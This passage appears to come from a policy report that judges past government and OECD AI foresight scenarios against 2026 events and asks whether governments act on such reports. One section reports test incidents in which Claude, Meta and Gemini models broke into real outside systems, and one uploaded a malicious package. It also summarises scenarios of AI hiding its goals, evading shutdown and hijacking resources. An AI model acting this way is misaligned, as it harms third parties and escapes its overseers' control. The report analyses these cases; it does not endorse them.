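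A trend team could track such figures from one edition to the next, along with how often officials overrule AI and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If officials kept catching the errors as AI took on more decisions, that would be good evidence against gradual loss of control. A broad report could publish that evidence as readily as evidence of a decline.

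## How well did earlier reports anticipate AI?

Earlier foresight reports usually got the direction of AI right but underestimated its speed. The main statements about technology in the EU's trend reports of 2015 and 2019 are too general to be judged right or wrong. The UK's Government Office for Science was more specific in 2023, but developments went beyond the mildest of its five scenarios within three years.

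### Two European reports on 2030

The EU's 2015 and 2019 reports share the main title *Global Trends to 2030*. The 2015 report, from ESPAS, lists five trends, including a technological revolution that transforms societies "in almost every aspect". Its summary of that trend is about digitisation and does not single out AI.

ESPAS expected large gains in productivity and welfare. It also warned that the disruption might include higher unemployment, more inequality and a poorer middle class, and that the EU was "even less prepared" for this revolution than it had been for globalisation. Unemployment in the EU fell over the next decade. That doesn't refute the warning, and it is hard to think of any result that would, because ESPAS wrote only that these things "may" happen and was looking as far as 2030.

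The same report lists four possible bad surprises: a massive financial crisis, a major pandemic, a large-scale energy crisis and a conflict in the Asia-Pacific region. Two of them, the pandemic and the energy crisis, reached Europe within seven years. ESPAS was quite good at naming shocks, but AI is not on the list, and the nearest entry among the good surprises is a "truly inclusive digital revolution".

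Gaub (2019), in *Global Trends to 2030*, sorted developments by how certain they were. Megatrends, such as climate change and urbanisation, were nearly impossible to alter within a decade. Catalysts moved faster, were less certain, and could speed up or slow down other trends. Game-changers were decisions that people had yet to make. She put technology among the catalysts, under the heading "Technology will sprint ahead", and listed managing new technologies as one of seven game-changers.

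This classification has held up well, because AI has advanced much faster than ageing or urbanisation and its effects depend heavily on what governments and companies decide. It is more useful than the later ESPAS report's list of ten trends, which treats technology and demography as the same kind of trend.

In the foreword to the 2019 report, Ann Mettler, who chaired ESPAS, wrote that Europeans lagged behind China and the United States in technologies "from Artificial Intelligence to quantum computing". This was an accurate description of 2019 rather than a forecast, and ESPAS's figures for 2025 show that Europe had not caught up.

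Other statements in the 2019 report are easier to check than its claim that technology would sprint, which nobody will be able to verify. Mettler expected only three European countries to be among the world's eight largest economies by 2030, and Gaub gave an estimate that the world would be 1.5 degrees warmer than before industrialisation. Anyone can look up both figures in 2031.

The table adds some dated statements from later reports.

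| Who and when | Statement | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAS, 2015 | Technology will transform almost every aspect of society | Too vague to judge |
| ESPAS, 2015 | A list of possible game-changers | AI missing |
| ESPAS, 2019 | Europe is behind the US and China in AI | Right |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | By 2025 automation will create 97 million jobs and displace 85 million (an estimate it cited) | Precise, but nobody can count the jobs |
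| Government Office for Science, 2023 | A few large companies will probably dominate frontier AI over the next few years | Right so far |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Highly capable open-source AI could emerge | Right, though it was only a possibility |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | AI may write its own code "in the longer term" | Wrong about the timing |

Statisticians cannot reliably check the jobs estimate, even though it gives a number and a date. When a company closes a call centre and opens a data team, they have no reliable way to decide which of those jobs automation displaced or created, and they cannot produce totals for the whole world.

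The reports' clear successes are mostly about who would lead in AI, and their clear error is about how soon AI would gain a particular ability. Leadership depends on money, talent and computing power, which change slowly enough for officials to observe, but new abilities can arrive between two editions. ESPAS published no edition between 2019 and 2024, so its latest was more than three years old when ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

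### The UK office revises its own scenarios

The British scenarios are a better test than the trend reports because the same office wrote two sets using much the same method and explained the changes between them in an annex.

The mildest scenario in the first set was AI Disappoints. In 2025, high-profile AI systems are delayed because developers can't make them accurate enough. Investors pull out in an "AI bust" that causes a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups fail, and money moves to fusion energy and quantum computing. In 2030, most jobs have hardly changed, and AI still struggles with multi-step tasks such as complex reasoning and usually needs close supervision.

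The office consulted members of the public, who disagreed about whether this was plausible. Some found it realistic because earlier waves of hype had come to nothing, while others expected society's appetite for "the next big thing" to drive AI forward.

The second group was right about 2025. According to the Government Office for Science's 2026 report, capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The number of people using ChatGPT each week roughly quadrupled between mid-2024 and late 2025, to about 800 million. The office did not publish the first set, with its story of a bust, until April 2025, the same year the bust was supposed to happen.

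The office also cites data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In METR's tests, the length of software tasks that AI completes about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The office treats this measure as one of many sources on progress and warns that it does not show that AI is equally autonomous in other kinds of work, but it also reports early signs of AI completing tasks that take people weeks.

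#### From AI Disappoints to Slow Burn

In the 2026 set, the scenario for slow progress changed from AI Disappoints to Slow Burn, which describes much more capable AI. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The office explains that AI is now "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the most advanced abilities take longer to arrive.

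The new edition still includes a financial crash, but it now comes in 2028 and does not cause a recession in the UK. Crash dates are notoriously hard to predict, though a sceptic could object that a team that moves the crash three years later in each edition will never have to admit a mistake. The office also changed AI's role in the scenario. The crash used to follow from AI that did not work well enough, but now AI is already useful, and competition after the crash makes it cheaper.

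#### From AI "Wild West" to Open Frontier

In the second revision, the office turned AI "Wild West" into Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 to show that progress slows in this scenario instead of continuing. This revision is easier to misread than the first, because the lower score makes it look as if the office had become less impressed by AI.

A score of 1 means the least that the office considers plausible for 2030, and that minimum rose between the two sets. The "moderately capable" systems of the old scenario scored 3, while AI that beats experts at software engineering scores 1 in the new one. Comparing the descriptions, rather than the scores, therefore shows how the office's expectations changed.

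Some of the other revisions provide little information about AI. For example, the office raised adoption from 3 to 5 in the scenario about job losses because AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. That was equally true in 2023, so this change corrected the office's reasoning, whereas the office raised the minimum in response to events.

### Slow progress and the events of 2026

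The OECD's slowest scenario went out of date even faster, in the month it was published. Hobbs and colleagues, who published it in February 2026 with evidence up to October 2025, projected that if progress stalled, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take 4 hours in mid-2030. The British figure from the same month, which uses the same kind of measure, was already 12 hours.

Hobbs and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that AI progress would halt completely. They thought some useful new algorithms were likely to appear before 2030, and that larger models and more training in reasoning would probably bring at least small improvements. They still kept the scenario because they judged the evidence too weak to exclude it.

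The paper's next two scenarios may also turn out to be too low, at least for software. In the scenario where progress slows, AI can do two-day tasks by mid-2030. If these are 24-hour days, as the paper's arithmetic suggests, the length of tasks AI can do needed to double only twice more after February 2026. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, that would happen by April 2027. In the scenario where progress continues, AI can do 24-day (576-hour) tasks by mid-2030. That takes about five and a half doublings from February 2026. AI would get there in spring 2029 at the older pace, a year ahead of the scenario, or in summer 2027 at the faster pace of the two years before February 2026.

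These dates are extrapolations, and progress could slow. But it would have to slow considerably, and fairly soon, for the OECD's middle scenarios to be right about software.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the Government Office for Science expects AI in 2030 to "remain limited at producing novel insights". In November 2026, five months after the office published this, the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

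The office could be defended on the grounds that AI might be excellent at mathematics in 2030 and still have few new ideas about anything else. The office expects AI to do best in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answer, and it counts certain parts of mathematics among them. A proof is easier to check than a business strategy or a theory of history.

This defence is only partly convincing. Checking a proof is a different task from finding one, and a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years surely required new ideas. The office's own examples also weaken the defence. In its two slow scenarios, AI outperforms experts in subjects such as software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. The office adds mathematics only in the scenarios where progress continues. So in mathematics, AI in 2026 already resembled the office's middle description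 of 2030.

The rest of the slow scenarios may still prove accurate. Producing a proof doesn't show that AI can negotiate a contract, keep a skill it learned on the job or judge which of a minister's goals matters most. It also doesn't show how many firms will use AI. Slow Burn could still be a good guide to adoption and jobs, even though its estimate of AI's abilities is already too low in places. A department that uses it for a stress test in 2027 should keep its account of hesitant employers and rewrite the paragraph on capability.

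### Models that broke into real systems

Events in the summer of 2026 also tested the scenarios' treatment of control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

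Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. Other developers had similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

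Of the British scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI (2023) is the closest match to what happened in 2026, and it describes those events fairly well. In it, AI systems with no secret plan hijack other people's data and computing power because they put finishing the task ahead of avoiding damage.

But in June 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure, the office merged this scenario into Take-Off, where the leading system hides its goals. Open Frontier still includes systems that escape their operators' control, but they evade shutdown and gather resources over time, which goes well beyond the four cases. In Slow Burn, the misbehaviour is much milder, such as an agent deleting its user's emails. The 2026 set has no scenario centred on capable systems that do serious damage simply because they are careless, although the best public evidence of misalignment is now of that kind.

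The incidents do not amount to loss of control, because they began with a human mistake and happened in tests, and the developers could investigate them afterwards. But they do show that a model can enter other people's systems without trying to escape. An official who prepares only for a deceptive AI might overlook the routine precaution of checking whether a test environment has an internet connection.

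### How forecasters did

Forecasters outside government also underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. The public missed by the most, along with superforecasters, who have good records on other subjects. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

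Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but he still predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be only 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

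Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake as the British and OECD teams, which makes those teams look less careless. The forecasts also cast some doubt on how the OECD chose its interviewees, because none of the nine specialists worked for an AI company, and leaders of those companies were the only group whose forecasts erred in the other direction. A team could interview both company leaders and outside specialists and publish their answers separately.

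Todd's review does not show that company leaders are the best forecasters of AI. It covers many forecasts, but they all depended on the same eighteen months of rapid progress, so they are closer to one test than to hundreds. Anyone who always expects rapid progress would look accurate over that period. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same leaders would have come last.

The forecasters do have one clear advantage over the foresight teams. They gave numbers and dates, so Todd could work out who was wrong and by how much, and the forecasters can adjust.

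### Can a scenario be wrong?

Foresight teams can easily answer any criticism of their record by saying that they don't aim to predict the future. The Government Office for Science states that its scenarios are "not predictions". But in 2015 ESPAS still described foresight as "providing predictions of what could happen", while admitting that predictions "rarely prove wholly accurate". In 2019 Gaub wrote that foresight is "much more about shaping the future than predicting it".

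The answer is partly right. If a team writes five scenarios that cannot all come true, most of them have to fail, and if all five stayed plausible for years, they were probably too similar. A plateau in AI was a reasonable possibility in 2023, so it would be unfair to blame the office for including AI Disappoints just because the plateau did not come.

However, the reports also contain forecasts, which can be wrong. Gaub says a forecast establishes a future fact, such as how many people will have internet access, while foresight interprets that fact, for instance by working out what more connections would mean for trade. The office's statement that a few companies will probably dominate frontier AI is a forecast, and should be judged as one even though the whole document is called foresight.

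#### Whether the range contained what happened

It is fairer to judge the scenarios by whether the set as a whole covered what happened, and the first British set did well by this standard. By late 2026 the world had capable open models (as in AI "Wild West"), reckless systems (as in Unpredictable Advanced AI) and rapid progress at the frontier (as in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge). No single scenario combined all three developments, but a department that had worked through all five scenarios would already have considered each of them.

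The weakness of this test is that a team can pass it by making its range of scenarios very wide. The OECD's scenarios run from a plateau at the 2025 level to AI that surpasses people at most things, so almost nothing could fall outside them. Tasks that take a month (720 hours) are 180 times as long as the 4-hour tasks in the slowest scenario. The length of tasks AI could do had grown by the same factor, from 4 minutes to 12 hours, in the 23 months before the OECD published its scenarios.

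A range should therefore get credit for being narrow as well as for being right. Suppose AI completes ten-day tasks in mid-2030. Both the OECD's full range and the much narrower range between its middle scenarios, from two to 24 days, would contain this result. The narrow range would deserve more credit because it would have been more informative to a planner. But if the result were three months, only the full range would contain it. To weigh the two ranges against each other, a judge has to know how confident the team was in the narrow one, which is impossible to tell without probabilities.

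#### Why an early review finds underestimates

A review in 2026 is also bound to find more underestimates than overestimates, because it comes before the scenarios' deadline. AI's abilities rarely decline, so a slow scenario is proved wrong as soon as AI exceeds the scenario's limit, which can happen years early. A fast scenario cannot be proved wrong until its date arrives. Take-Off, for example, cannot be ruled out in December 2026 because its decisive changes begin in 2029. In 2031, some of the fast scenarios may look as mistaken as AI Disappoints does now.

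Gaub cites one study which found that foresight studies over the previous 70 years had all been pessimistic, and another which found that greater pessimism did not make them more accurate. With AI, it is also unclear which scenario is the pessimistic one. The AI Disappoints scenario is pessimistic about the technology, but the public liked it best.

A foresight team could make its next set of scenarios much easier to judge by giving each one a few dated figures, without assigning probabilities. The Government Office for Science already tells departments to ask how they would know which future they were heading towards, and what they would have to measure. It could answer this for its own scenarios by stating, for each one, the length of tasks AI can complete in 2028, the share of firms that let AI act without approval, and the number of serious incidents in a year. If the actual figure for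 any of these fell outside the range covered by all five scenarios, the office would know well before 2030 that the range was too narrow.

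## Do governments act on these reports?

Governments use some of these reports in their planning, but there is very little public evidence that a report has changed a decision. The clearest exception is from August 2025, when the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, scrapped a draft of *Global Trends* and abolished the team that produced it, because her staff objected to the draft's contents.

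### Reading, using and deciding

Suppose a transport ministry planning a commuter railway receives a set of AI scenarios. If officials open the document, they have read it. If they estimate how many people would still commute in each scenario, they have used it in planning. If those estimates lead them to build a shorter line, the document has changed a decision.

A citation shows that someone read a report, and a description of how a plan was made can show that planners used it. It is much harder to prove that a report changed a decision, because that requires knowing what officials would have done without it. Two drafts of the same plan might show this, as might testimony from someone who was present when the decision was made.

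Governments keep most advice to ministers private, so proof that a report influenced a decision rarely becomes public. A stress test may also confirm that a plan is sound, in which case the report was useful even though the plan didn't change. Missing evidence therefore doesn't show that a report had no effect. But most claims of influence come from the bodies that write the reports, which have an interest in appearing influential.

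| Report | Where it went | Read? | Used in planning? | Changed a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2030 scenarios | UK health department | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| *Global Strategic Trends*, 7th edition | *Future Operating Environments 2040* | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| *Global Strategic Trends*, 7th edition | Strategic Defence Review 2025 | Probably | Announced beforehand | Not shown |
| ESPAS reports of 2015 and 2019 | European Commission's priorities | Probably | Not shown | Inferred from timing alone |
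| OECD's first AI scenarios | OECD Global Strategy Group | Yes | Yes, according to a co-chair | Not shown |
| OECD's scenarios for 2030 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Draft of *Global Trends*, 2025 | Director of National Intelligence | Yes | No | Yes, to abolish the team |

### The health department's "deep dive"

The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its AI scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, though popularity is weak evidence of influence. The best-documented use of any of these reports is by the Department of Health and Social Care. In a case study published by the office, two of the department's officials describe step by step how it adapted the 2026 scenarios.

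The department first treated high AI capability as given. It reasoned that advanced AI will exist whatever the health service does, so the open question is how the UK deploys, governs and profits from it. Staff then rewrote four of the other five uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | The office's question | The health department's question |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Who controls the best AI, and how cheap and open is it? | Can the health system deploy AI at scale, and on whom would it then depend? |
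| Security | Does AI stay under control, and how much do criminals exploit it? | Can governance manage the risks without making the UK less competitive? |
| Adoption | How widely do people use AI, and how much autonomy do they give it? | How deeply does AI enter the system, and does this build British capability or tie the UK to a supplier's platform? |
| Global cooperation | How far do countries work together on AI? | Does the UK build its AI or buy it, and can it influence international standards? |

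The fifth, labour displacement, has no rewritten version in the case study, though the department examined the workforce later.

In the second phase, staff chose the three scenarios with more capable AI, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to make the test harder. They asked the same two sets of questions about each scenario, which made the answers comparable. The strategic questions were how ready the system was, who would capture the value, and how the UK would compare with competitors. The other set covered effects on the health system, social care, patients' experience, staff and equity.

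In the third phase, the department interviewed people from the AI sector, clinicians, regulators, academics and officials. It asked them whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and dangers each would bring. Staff anonymised the transcripts, sorted the answers by theme and used them to refine the scenarios. The list of interviewees does not include patients, although patients' experience was one of the subjects.

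#### What the selection left out

Assuming high capability looks sensible, since AI has already surpassed parts of the office's two slow scenarios. But dropping those scenarios also narrowed the range of adoption levels. The remaining three score 4, 5 and 4 for adoption, so none shows what would happen if AI were excellent but hospitals hardly used it, even though the department had asked how deeply AI would enter the system.

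The department also lost Open Frontier, in which attackers are generally ahead of defenders. Hospitals hold sensitive records and cannot easily stop work during a cyberattack, so this scenario would have tested them in a way that Augmented Growth does not.

#### What followed

The case study does not report any decision. It explains how the department refined the scenarios, but not which existing strategies it tested or whether any of them failed.

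According to *DHSC:FGO:AI Futures deep dive*, a contract notice on Stotles, a website that tracks public contracts, the department awarded £50,000 to the company Frazer-Nash Consultancy for a project of that name. This is probably the project in the case study, which also calls its subject a futures "deep dive". The consultants were to look for gaps in the system's readiness and define two or three actions, but neither document names the actions. The notice also says that choices over the next 12 to 18 months would have lasting consequences, so the work could have influenced important decisions.

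If the department later favours British suppliers of AI, the scenarios may not be the reason. The department seems to have been concerned about autonomy before it worked with the scenarios, since the contract gave "safeguarding UK strategic autonomy" as part of the project's purpose, and all four rewritten uncertainties are about dependence or competitiveness.

### *Global Strategic Trends* and British defence

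The UK Ministry of Defence claims that every edition of *Global Strategic Trends* since 2003 has informed top-level documents, including the National Security Strategy and successive defence reviews. "Informed" could describe either a minor or a major influence. The ministry was more specific when it announced the sixth edition in *Defence Secretary to launch report warning of future threats to UK* (2018), naming its Arctic strategy, its space strategy and its approach to autonomous systems as areas where the work had been evident. It did not say how any of these would have differed without the reports.

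#### The Strategic Defence Review

The UK Ministry of Defence published the seventh edition in September 2024 and wrote that it "will be an important body of evidence" for the defence review that the new government had just announced. The ministry was stating an intention, eight months before the reviewers finished.

*Global Strategic Trends* came out early enough that it could have informed the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review*. According to the review, its three external reviewers gathered information from July to September 2024, tested the ministry's answers with more than 150 experts in October and November, and wrote their conclusions by May 2025. *Global Strategic Trends* appeared just as the first phase was ending.

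The contents overlap too. The reviewers describe two accelerating trends in the world up to 2040, rapid technological change and competition between powers, against a background of climate change, terrorism and uneven population growth. Four of these five correspond to drivers in *Global Strategic Trends*. But almost anyone writing about defence in 2024 would have named technology and competition between powers.

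The reviewers do not cite *Global Strategic Trends* in any of the 107 footnotes or mention it in the account of their process, where they single out parliamentary committee reports as "invaluable" and mention Australia's defence review. Its ideas could still have reached them indirectly, since the ministry's staff had access to the report and the ministry answered the reviewers' questions in writing.

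Any influence from foresight reports would matter most here in decisions about AI. The reviewers make greater use of AI and autonomy an immediate priority for the armed forces, and ask for a protected fund for AI and a new centre for uncrewed systems. Their main justification is Ukraine, where cheap drones have changed the cost of fighting. The war, which officers could watch every day, was probably more persuasive than a forecast for 2055.

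#### *Future Operating Environments 2040*

The report that the Ministry of Defence published in March 2026 for people who design the future force provides better evidence of use. The report works out what each of the five worlds in *Global Strategic Trends* would mean for defence, looks for features that the worlds have in common, and sorts the results into three groups.

- "Good bets" appear in all the futures, so force designers should deal with them directly.
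- "Probable bets" appear in many of the futures, and designers would be prudent to prepare for them.
- "High impact, low probability" bets are unlikely but would have profound consequences. Planners should either write a contingency plan or consciously accept the risk of not having one.

This makes scenarios useful to planners. The third group is especially sensible because it requires someone to accept a risk openly instead of forgetting it.

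However, the method is weaker for AI than for geopolitics. The ministry describes the five worlds as varying in technological progress, but AI progresses at the same speed in all of them. A force built around AI-guided drones could do well in all five and count as a good bet, even though nobody had checked how it would do if AI improved twice as fast and made those drones obsolete in three years.

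The ministry has also moved its foresight staff closer to the people they advise. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page, the old foresight unit closed after a reorganisation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* page describes its successor, which combines foresight with force design inside the new Military Strategic Headquarters. This should make the foresight easier to use, but the same organisation now writes the scenarios and applies them. The 2026 report is therefore less independent evidence of demand for foresight than a request from the Treasury would be.

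### Did ESPAS foreshadow the Commission's priorities?

*Future-Proofing Europe*, a 2024 article by the think tank ICFG, now called the Centre for Future Generations, makes a much larger claim about influence. It calls earlier ESPAS reports "pivotal in anticipating key shifts in EU policy" and gives two examples. The 2019 report highlighted climate change before Ursula von der Leyen's Commission made the European Green Deal its central project. An edition that ICFG dates to 2014 called for a stronger international role before Jean-Claude Juncker's Commission concentrated on foreign policy.

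The second example may have the order of events wrong. ICFG appears to mean the report that ESPAS published in 2015, but Juncker's Commission took office in November 2014.

The ESPAS report came before the Green Deal, but that doesn't prove it influenced the policy. In the spring of 2019, schoolchildren across Europe were striking over climate change, and Green parties gained seats in that May's European elections. Either is a more likely cause of the Green Deal than a foresight report. The European Commission is also a member of ESPAS, so the same officials may have shaped both the report and the policy.

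Any overlap between the report and the Commission's policies could also easily be coincidence, because a report that covers most of the big subjects in public life is bound to touch on whatever a new Commission chooses to do. A fairer test would count the warnings the Commission ignored as well as those it seemed to follow. It would be better still to find an internal paper from 2019 in which officials cited ESPAS when choosing between the Green Deal and something else.

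ICFG does not quite claim that the reports caused the policies, since "anticipating" them can mean just predicting them. Predicting policies correctly is useful to a lobbyist, but it isn't the purpose of ESPAS.

### Where the OECD's scenarios went

The OECD has produced two sets of AI scenarios, which reached different audiences. Michael Schönstein, a co-chair of the expert group behind the first set, called it a "key input" to the Global Strategy Group, where senior officials from member countries discuss long-term questions. He was well placed to know, but he was also describing his own group's success. The OECD summary of his remarks doesn't mention any decision that resulted from the scenarios.

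The second set, the four scenarios for 2030 by Hobbs and colleagues, reached more readers through the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain. The report includes the scenarios through a collaboration with the OECD and presents all four as plausible.

The idea then reached at least one government. In *International AI safety report 2026*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources tells readers that AI progress by 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically, and concludes that policymakers need to manage the risks. The department also points out that the safety report itself makes no specific policy recommendations. This makes the report easier for many countries to accept, but leaves each of them to work out what to do.

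Members of the OECD's expert group had seen this problem in November 2024, when Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the safety report, presented a draft to them. They said governments needed better ways to use scientific assessments in policymaking, and suggested keeping reports on the science separate from reports on policy responses.

Wide circulation also spreads mistakes. An official who read about the OECD's slowest scenario in an international scientific report would have had little reason to suspect that it was already out of date.

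### The end of the American series

Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends* within the National Intelligence Council, as part of a large reduction of her office. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of poor analysis and of pursuing a partisan agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for the closure. ODNI expected the whole reduction to save more than $700 million a year and lists savings for several other bodies it was closing or shrinking, such as $40 million for an intelligence university, but it gives no figure for the Strategic Futures Group.

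Critics give a different explanation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that the findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that *Global Trends* had ever pursued a political agenda. He said that without it the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change.

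Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the draft. ODNI quotes no passage from it and does not say which standard the analysts broke, so readers cannot check the charge of poor analysis. The complaint about the president's priorities is weak, because a finding can be inconvenient to a president and still be correct. The motive the critics allege is plausible, and the 2021 edition had treated the environment as one of its four basic forces. But their account is second-hand, and some of them served in the administration under which analysts prepared the draft.

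The publication schedule made such a clash likely, because the group did most of its work under one president and published in the first months of the next. Whenever the White House changed parties, the new administration's first long-range report came from analysts who had been working under the other party. Earlier administrations tolerated this.

#### A successor?

ODNI reassigned some of the other work it was cutting. The National Intelligence Council, for example, was to take over functions from the centre on foreign influence, and another university was to run the intelligence courses. The fact sheet doesn't name anyone to take over the long-range report. In the same document, Gabbard tells the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term gaps instead of long-term concepts that might not prove relevant, which suggests that the objection went beyond one draft.

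The National Intelligence Council still exists and could resume the series. The office also came under new leadership in 2026, which can reverse its predecessor's decisions. However, as Straight Arrow News points out, a new team would need months to gather the material. The office would have to start well before the election to have an edition ready for the president inaugurated in January 2029.

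### Is Europe prepared for AI that matches people?

European foresight is harder to abolish, because nine institutions own ESPAS and no single leader can close it. But the American research organisation RAND and the Centre for Future Generations argue that Europe is not adequately prepared for AI that can match people at cognitive work.

The think tank ICFG had already made part of this case in 2024, when it criticised ESPAS for expecting generative AI to become a "peer in human collaboration" towards 2040. It argued that AI might reach that level much sooner and that generative AI is only one part of a broader class of general-purpose systems. This objection has held up well for software.

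Before the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of general-purpose AI, there were signs that could have helped governments act earlier. ICFG blames their failure to do so on a lack of institutions whose job is to notice such signs and make decision-makers respond.

Hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is. After any crisis it is easy to find someone who predicted it, while people forget the warnings that came to nothing. A government that acted on every warning would waste a lot of money. But preparation can cost little compared with the damage from a crisis. ICFG quotes ESPAS's example that early warning systems and medical stockpiles cost a trivial amount compared with a pandemic.

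ICFG also disputes that regulation is the main reason Europe trails in technology, and blames a lack of scale and ambition instead. It recalls that in 1962 NASA was buying every integrated circuit in the world for the Moon programme, which helped create the American chip industry. If ICFG is right, preparing for human-level AI depends partly on what Europe builds and buys, and a report that covers only regulation will miss much of the problem.

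The argument implies that writing more about AI in EU foresight reports will not be enough. Neither ESPAS's warning of a historic disruption nor the Commission's call to reflect on extreme scenarios obliged anyone to act. The EU could require the Commission to answer each ESPAS report in writing within six months, saying which warnings it accepts, which it rejects and who will act. Outsiders could then check whether a report had changed anything.

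A five-year cycle is also too slow for AI. ESPAS could agree on triggers in advance. For example, if AI could reliably do a month of an accountant's work, the Commission would have to publish an estimate of the effect on tax revenue within 90 days. Choosing the trigger would be difficult, and officials might argue about whether AI had reached it, but that argument would at least decide whether the Commission had to act.
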